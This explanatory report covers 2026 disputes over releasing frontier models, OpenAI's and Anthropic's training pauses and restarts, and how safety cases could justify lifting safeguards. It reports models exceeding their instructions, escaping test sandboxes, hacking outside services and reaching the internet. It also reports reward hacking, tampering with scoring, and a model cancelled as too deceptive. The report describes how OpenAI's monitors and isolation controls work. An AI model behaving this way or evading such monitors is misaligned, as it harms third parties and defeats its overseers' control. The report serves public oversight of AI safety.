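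The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is weaker support for lifting the order than it may seem. If the technique was minor, as Anthropic said, blocking it made the public little safer and inconvenienced programmers. But attackers could look for another way around the safeguards if officials were right that the technique exposed a deeper weakness. CAISI's examination of all the safeguards was more relevant, but the public has only Anthropic's short summary of it. According to that summary, the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, which, if true, leaves the government to explain why Fable 5 had to stay offline for more than two weeks.

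Part of the answer may be that officials wanted a different relationship with the company. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to quickly report significant ways to bypass those safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. These promises addressed the complaint about trust more directly than the classifier did.

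Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The criterion is reasonable, although Anthropic benefits from proposing a scale that supports its side of the argument. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same question on 12 June.

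### The executive order on vetting

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a system for examining models before release.

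Under the system, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Through a voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Sacks said that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and that the government would review only models that were a big step forward in hacking ability.

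That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it created for government review. But the order leaves officials' powers under other laws intact, and ten days later Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock argued that Congress never designed export-control powers for publicly available AI systems, especially ones that people use over the internet without receiving a copy.

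### Why OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in late June, before agencies had built the new system. It showed the government the models and its plans for them. On 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced that it was releasing them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The limit covered Sol, the most capable version, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna.

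OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partner companies. According to Techopedia, Lutnick had reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

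OpenAI's own rules would have allowed it to release GPT-5.6 Sol straight to the public with suitable safeguards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the Critical level in cybersecurity, which its later model Astra reached. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. But it accepted that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model, and gave this as its own reason for a gradual release.

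But OpenAI objected to the government's role. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI went along with the request because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a broad release.

The limit lasted 13 days. OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would release all three versions on 9 July, and did so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI had done more testing and that OpenAI had sent experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Axios gave no test results and named no standard the model had to meet.

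The government may not have delayed the release by much. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, so the company might have waited until about 9 July anyway. Without the government, though, it could have chosen its own early customers.

### The government as decision-maker

A government has advantages over a company in making these decisions. The NSA may know which foreign hackers are active and which American systems they could break into, but a developer usually doesn't. Officials can compare unreleased models from several companies. The government can also impose the same delay on every American developer, and it earns nothing from selling Claude or ChatGPT.

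In June 2026, however, the government published no criteria for withdrawing a model or letting it return. The closest it came was an unnamed official's remark to Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which the official said would give the government time to strengthen national security systems. The treatment of Sol roughly fits that rule, because OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. But nobody outside the government could tell how capable a model had to be to count as Mythos-level.

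When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone choose when to release a model. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark, or with Lutnick's statement that the government had approved Fable 5. It also ignores the pressure on OpenAI. Two weeks before Sol's preview, the government had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it broke the export order. A company that has just seen this happen to a competitor will find it difficult to refuse a voluntary request. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

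Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test, developers could train their models to do badly on it, and foreign governments would learn what worries American officials. But without revealing the test, the government could describe the kind of ability that triggers a review, name the person who decides, set a deadline and let companies appeal. OpenAI's published framework already describes the dangerous abilities it looks for in much more detail than officials did in June.

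Anthropic's statement of 12 June accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as Paubox reported. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration had gutted agencies and was open to outside influence, which made its judgement of AI risks hard to trust.

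The June order gives some grounds for that concern. Phone calls from Amazon and five other companies prompted it, and Axios did not name the other five, so readers cannot tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic. Officials may also want to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour, and outsiders cannot rule this out without published criteria.

### Who can use these models now

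Anthropic still offers the public a Fable model with safeguards and vetted users the matching Mythos model, a division it introduced in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported this arrangement when version 5.1 came out in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair. Security teams and biologists now apply through separate programmes, and some customers can benefit from Mythos without using it directly.

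| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | The public | The same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work |
| Claude Security | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Mythos scans their code and returns flaws and suggested repairs |
| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams, in three tiers | Fewer blocks on hacking-related work, on Mythos and other Claude models |
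| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted researchers | Advanced biology abilities |

The original Glasswing partners move into the cyber programme's Specialized Access tier. Anthropic explained its use of indirect access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026): it considers a model most dangerous when a user can steer it directly. Customers who receive only a list of flaws and repairs cannot ask for an exploit, though someone still has to make sure they scan only code they own.

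A model's name no longer reliably indicates how dangerous it is. On one of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations in September, scored 61.7%. In April, Anthropic protected the public mainly by keeping its best hacking model away from almost everyone. It now relies far more on classifiers, so a serious bypass would matter more than it did in April.

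## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and how they ended

The disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about who could use a finished model. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own research, mostly after models had escaped test environments or taken unauthorised actions on the internet. A company that ends such a pause is lifting a safety restriction on itself. It needs more evidence to restart than to stop, for the same reasons that OpenAI needed little evidence to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when they had enough evidence to restart.

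### A research model that OpenAI took away from its own staff

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 affected a research model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and reported back when they ran into the limits of their working environment, but this one often kept trying to get past them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the tests before deployment had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

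Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. The test was sensible because it covered the same failures that had caused the pause. But OpenAI gave no numbers and acknowledged that the model did not always misbehave again in the replay. OpenAI also rated the severity itself. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process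 it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

This evidence was probably enough, because OpenAI was restoring access to a few monitored employees and could easily withdraw it. The public learned of the pause and the restart together, several weeks after staff had begun using the model again.

### The stops after the Hugging Face incident

A day later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models involved had also hacked four other services. The models were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on its main training runs, and did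 not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI soon eased its blanket stop on research models that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code, then cleared the stopped work one item at a time. Work could resume only if it was safe under the new controls, and some of it had to be changed first. Over the following weeks, OpenAI defined requirements that included stronger isolation for anything that ran untrusted code, and network controls designed so that one breach could not by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI moved safety research into the new environments first. On 18 August, "a significant number" of projects involving Astra or hacking were still waiting.

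Clearing projects one by one makes sense because the danger varies so much between them. But OpenAI described only the rules, so outsiders could not tell how strictly it had applied them. It could have published how many projects it stopped, and how many of those it cleared unchanged, altered or abandoned. Those four figures would have shown whether the review was more than a formality, without revealing security secrets.

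The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a separate decision and covered the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. It gave two main reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and added that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. Sam Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath a blunter reason, that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi took this as confirmation that misalignment was the main reason for slowing down.

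OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and gave no start or end date. It also named no test that its systems had to pass before training could resume. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. By that measure, two weeks could have been too long or far too short, depending on what OpenAI found.

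Forlini pointed out that the new controls would be hard to judge until OpenAI explained the hack in full. OpenAI and two outside organisations that had examined what went wrong published their reports on the incident later in August, after the training had resumed.

### Why OpenAI restarted its largest run

OpenAI was more cautious with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. On 18 August it said this run would stay on hold while smaller experiments checked the safeguards, assessed how models behaved and produced "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on 28 August and told the public on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

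OpenAI's stated reason was that new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. This addresses only part of the condition it had set, because a secure environment limits what a badly behaved model can reach but does not make the model behave well. OpenAI may have been relying on the good alignment results for Astra that it published in the same post, since the large run was for future versions of that model. But it did not say so, and good behaviour in one version is weak evidence about the next. Later in September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions.

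Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The post does not explain why the largest run could go ahead before them.

### Astra's Critical rating and the case for releasing it

*Path to Astra* also settled whether Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had been unable to rule out on 7 August. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

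Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which Sol had not managed in its own browser tests. The published examples cover only a few systems, so OpenAI might have argued about the word "many", but it seems to have been right to prefer the stricter rating.

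Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it planned to release the model. But OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release in the same post that gave it the rating, and the large training run for its successors had already been going for four days, so the rating did not stop any work. OpenAI had taken its precautions earlier, on 7 August, when it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. It disclosed its doubts within a day of reaching them, much faster than it disclosed most of the year's pauses.

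OpenAI's case for release addressed two dangers. One was that criminals would use Astra. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This was a large improvement but not enough by itself. If every attempt had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, independent of the others, which is a simplification, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that check requests, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts and searches for abuse after the fact.

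OpenAI also limited access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first, and that approved defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This limit was probably a better justification for the release than the refusal rate, because an ordinary user who tricked the model still had to get past the other safeguards.

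The other danger was that Astra would cause harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of solving the task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a second test, a reviewing system blocked an action the model tried to take, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

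A score of zero proves more when there are more tests. A model that cheats 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without cheating, but almost no chance of getting through 1,000. OpenAI designed the decoy test knowing what the last failure had looked like, so the test might miss a different kind of failure. As a second safeguard, OpenAI planned to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions in use and stop anything that looked unauthorised.

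These are reasonable grounds for a limited release, and OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. But nearly all the evidence came from its own tests. On 7 August OpenAI promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's abilities, yet the September post reports no results from them. The post also does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that is supposed to recommend which safeguards are sufficient, or name anyone who approved the decision.

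### What the new monitoring costs

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

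OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools, and all other internal use of Astra with tools. The 20% applies only to this monitored work. If it made up half of the computing OpenAI uses to run models for research, that total would rise by 10%, and if it made up a tenth, by 2%. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not disclose the share. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

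Forlini cites outside estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing just to investigate the hack. OpenAI has not given a cost for the engineering work or the delays, which may well have been more expensive.

Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, called the monitoring a "substantial compute tax" and suspected that it would have moved OpenAI's share price if the company had been publicly traded. Using this much compute on a safeguard is evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but it also gives the company a lasting reason to monitor less once public attention fades, and outsiders would have no way of noticing if it did.

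Reading a model's reasoning also does not always reveal what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. This is difficult in practice. Anthropic tries hard not to train on models' written reasoning, for the same reason, but found in the spring that a fraction of its runs had accidentally done so.

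### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, involving Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, revealed that the company had paused outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models in response and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules on which it trains unreleased models. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

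Anthropic restarted most of this work after adding a new classifier. When a model tries to break out, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic made a different version for training so that models would not learn to evade the monitoring. Outside testers had to agree to check that their environments were sealed, to tell the model explicitly what was off limits and to watch each test as it ran. Some high-risk training environments stayed on hold until staff could review them or a better classifier was ready.

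The new measures fit the problem, because Anthropic had found that it was largely relying on a single layer of defence. Whether they justified restarting depends on how often the classifier misses an attempt, which the main text of the post does not give. Anthropic also restarted before it had finished working out why its models had behaved this way. Its preliminary view was that they had explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and that they were too willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Good safeguards can work even when the cause of the behaviour is not fully understood, but safety then depends more on those safeguards.

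The post also disclosed earlier decisions unrelated to the summer's incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please its graders without doing the work properly. For example, it piled up disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Returning to an earlier version of a model during training is much like rolling back a public model, except that no users are affected.

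In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than the company could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and restored each of those only after fixing it. Repaired environments also had to be certified again before they could enter another training run. This is the clearest restart condition that either company has described. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in training too long.

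An experiment supports Anthropic's decision to check the training environments as well as strengthen the barriers around them. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. Exploitable training environments can therefore produce the behaviour the barriers are meant to contain, though Anthropic does not claim they were the only cause of the incidents.

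In early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

In mid-August, after the incidents but before the post that disclosed the pauses, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. OpenAI announced its two-week pause a few days later. Axios called this a role reversal, and Heath asked what it would take to make Anthropic slow down.

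But Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after incidents that it reported on 30 July and 4 August, so the pause was very likely in force when it made this argument. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presented the later disclosure of the pause alongside the earlier statement.

The two positions are compatible. Anthropic argued that its models' abilities did not by themselves require a general halt, while the pauses covered particular tests and training tasks whose containment had failed. The argument is sound if safeguards are good enough for the danger, since stopping then adds little. But the incidents had just shown that some of Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough, and the company was acting accordingly. The contrast reported in August, with one leading developer pausing and the other seeing no need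 to, was based on what the two companies had chosen to announce.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models, and stopped using them with tools inside the company. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running.

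OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September because of the incident of 20 September. The same day, it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) covers the two announcements together, and a reader could easily mistake the incidents on government websites for the cause of the pause.

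OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders cannot check this condition, because it depends on the company's state of mind. OpenAI could have said, for example, that it would restart once its best models had spent a set amount of computing time attacking the new environment without escaping, which an outside assessor could have checked.

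OpenAI also decided never to resume the affected training run. The model had behaved this way even though the reward system already penalised it, so the company planned to start a new run with more work on alignment. This was more cautious than fixing the security gap and continuing, because further training might have built on whatever the model had already learned.

Training and internal use restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The document also set out a new rule that OpenAI's frontier models would train without internet access until the company was satisfied with its protections. After Hugging Face, OpenAI had cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. It now used its own models to attack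 those services. According to 凤凰网, the models found weaknesses in almost all of them that allowed limited internet access. OpenAI fixed software, tightened its network restrictions and informed suppliers.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI published for any of its restarts. The company looked hard for weaknesses, admitted finding many and changed its basic design as a result. The findings also reflect badly on the August restart. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August on the grounds that new security requirements were in place, and 23 days later a model reached the internet. OpenAI's environments were evidently less secure than it had believed. In its defence, the monitoring it had extended in August worked quickly, and the September incident did far less harm than the one in July.

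METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a short Reuters report, does not say whether the two groups found them before or after training restarted. If OpenAI had not fixed the vulnerabilities by 1 October, it again restarted too early.

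### When the public found out

| What stopped | Stopped | Resumed | Public learned of the stop | Public learned of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of the long-running model | No date given | "Several weeks" before 20 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI: research work after the Hugging Face incident | July | Item by item | 18 August | 18 August, in general terms |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | No date given | After two weeks | 18 August | 18 August, by implication |
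| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | No date given | 28 August | 18 August | 1 September |
| OpenAI: training, testing and internal tool use of its newest models | After the incident of 20 September | 1 October | 25 September | 23 October |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | After the incidents reported from 30 July | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August | 31 August |

OpenAI announced the September pause within five days of the incident that led to it, but took 22 days to announce that it had resumed training. In the meantime, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought that training was still paused. During this period, legislators were debating whether companies could be trusted to slow down, and competitors were deciding how fast to proceed.

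OpenAI could have announced the restart in one sentence on 1 October without revealing anything useful to an attacker. A company has good reasons to keep quiet about a security flaw until it has fixed it, so OpenAI could have published the technical details later.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. It also released six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. The framework addresses the first half of the problem, which is how the public learns that something has gone wrong. OpenAI could easily have made a similar promise to announce when training restarts.

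### The complaint that these pauses were ad hoc

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had demanded better evidence on mental health, called the pauses "a good first step". Speaking to Nolan (2026) for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers. He also wanted the companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. Gizmodo was harsher, accusing both companies of paying lip service to global rules while continuing their own development.

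Adler's criticism is accurate on both points. The pauses were unpredictable because the companies had not said beforehand which events would lead to one. OpenAI's framework bases its requirement to halt on a model's level of ability, so it applied to Astra but not to security failures like those of July and September. Outsiders also could not verify the pauses, because public information did not show whether OpenAI was training a model on 25 September or had resumed training on 1 October.

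Companies will have to improvise to some extent because nobody can write a rule for every kind of accident, but they could still commit to a minimum response. For example, a company could promise to stop all similar work if a model reaches the internet without permission, and to resume only after someone outside the company confirms that the problem is fixed. OpenAI had no such rule in September, but its response came close to stopping all similar work, which suggests that a company could tolerate a rule like this.

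Both companies largely accepted the criticism and replied that the solution had to cover the whole industry. Anthropic distinguished between one company putting safety ahead of speed and a system that stops all companies from racing. It called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Pachocki told reporters in August that developers and countries needed tools to coordinate a slowdown, and in September he said he hoped the industry would slow down, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In a policy post, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other companies, with or without government support. It also said it would argue for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

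Coordination would keep competitors from gaining ground during a pause. But neither company needed an agreement to publish its own triggers, set a testable condition for restarting or announce a restart on the day it happened. OpenAI has since made some progress on its own. In November it introduced guidelines for safety cases and began the trial of embedded assessors, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards for each stage from training to release.

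Government help looked unlikely in the short term. The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, Condon quoted President Trump saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine and expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI said in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

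## What evidence would justify lifting a safeguard

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would restart training when it was confident in its new safeguards, a condition outsiders could not check. Under a stricter standard, a developer would have to show that removing a safeguard will keep the risk it guards against below a level the developer set beforehand. The developer should have to prove this because it wants the change and holds most of the evidence. How much proof it needs depends on how bad the harm could be and whether it could restore the safeguard in time.

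### The parts of a safety case

Other dangerous industries use safety cases for this kind of proof. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The aviation, car and health industries also use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI companies learn to write and review them.

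A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough, together, to support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, for example from tests or inspections. The case also depends on assumptions, and if one is false, the conclusion may be false even if every test result is accurate.

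*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. With invented numbers, a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people is an expected harm of five deaths a year.

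The argument has three main steps: helping amateurs is the only serious way the assistant could cause this harm, the safeguards keep that risk below the limit, and the developer will keep the safeguards working. To support the second step, experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many hours this takes, then estimates how many amateurs would put in that much effort. If the assistant would save an attacker 200 hours of work but getting past the safeguards takes 300, the attacker is better off without it. If someone finds a way past them that takes 20 hours, the assistant saves the attacker a net 180 hours and the risk rises.

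This case assumes that the testers are better at evading safeguards than a typical amateur, that their requests resemble real ones, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason a case might fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of a sample case. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with human experts would understate the danger. An unanswered defeater shows where the developer needs more evidence, though it does not prove that the system is unsafe.

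*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges that some doubt will always remain. Writing the assumptions down at least gives people something specific to challenge. For instance, OpenAI's approval of the flattering GPT-4o update relied on the assumption that users do not reward flattery. If someone had been required to write that down, a colleague might well have objected.

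### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, three days before it restarted its paused training, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in AI training. It wrote that developers should have to set out their safety evidence in a structured document before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this document would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that an AI safety case would be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

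The documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. According to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, developers should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, keep attacking their own isolated environments to find weaknesses, and store records that nobody can alter. The training run should also pause automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert within a set time.

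A colleague should then look for flaws in the case, make a separate estimate of the risk, and write a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

Giving each leader a veto is much stricter than a majority vote. If three leaders each have a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss it about 22% of the time, but all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice their mistakes will not be independent, because they read the same document and work for the same company. If they all miss the same flaws, the chance that a flaw gets through stays at 30% however many of them hold a veto. The dissent report may therefore matter more than the number of vetoes, because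 it gives the leaders a second source of information.

OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, as 凤凰网 reported. This will help only if OpenAI rewards leaders who delay a valuable run for good reasons.

The most useful rule for judging a restart is that a developer should have a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. But the press accounts don't specify what level of risk should lead a leader to use the veto, and OpenAI said it was still implementing the recommendations and expected to change them.

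### The objections of safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases tend to concentrate on the finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody could find a serious problem in it. An aircraft is safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Its makers also run tests, for example of how the engines withstand bird strikes, but not crashing during testing is only part of the argument that the aircraft is safe.

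A developer that wants to remove a filter that blocks help with biological weapons needs more than a run of tests without harmful answers. It should also be able to explain why the model no longer needs the filter. For example, it may have removed the dangerous material from the training data, or a different safeguard may now stop the same requests. Such an explanation gives some reason to expect good behaviour in situations that nobody tested.

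The York group also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company already planned to do. They discuss a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That answers Greenblatt in principle, but a team that wants to continue its training run will still be tempted to write the conclusion before collecting the evidence.

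British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that most AI policies lack. A company must keep reducing risks until the expense and effort of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, a developer could not remove a safeguard merely because the remaining risk was under an acceptable limit. If the safeguard used 1% more computing and prevented a tenth of the remaining harm, the developer would probably have to keep it.

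### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a model fails with the same small probability *p* in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could plausibly be after a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

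| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day that this bound allows in 100 million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A developer with 30,000 clean tests can support a claim that its model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. With 100 million daily uses, the model could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300.

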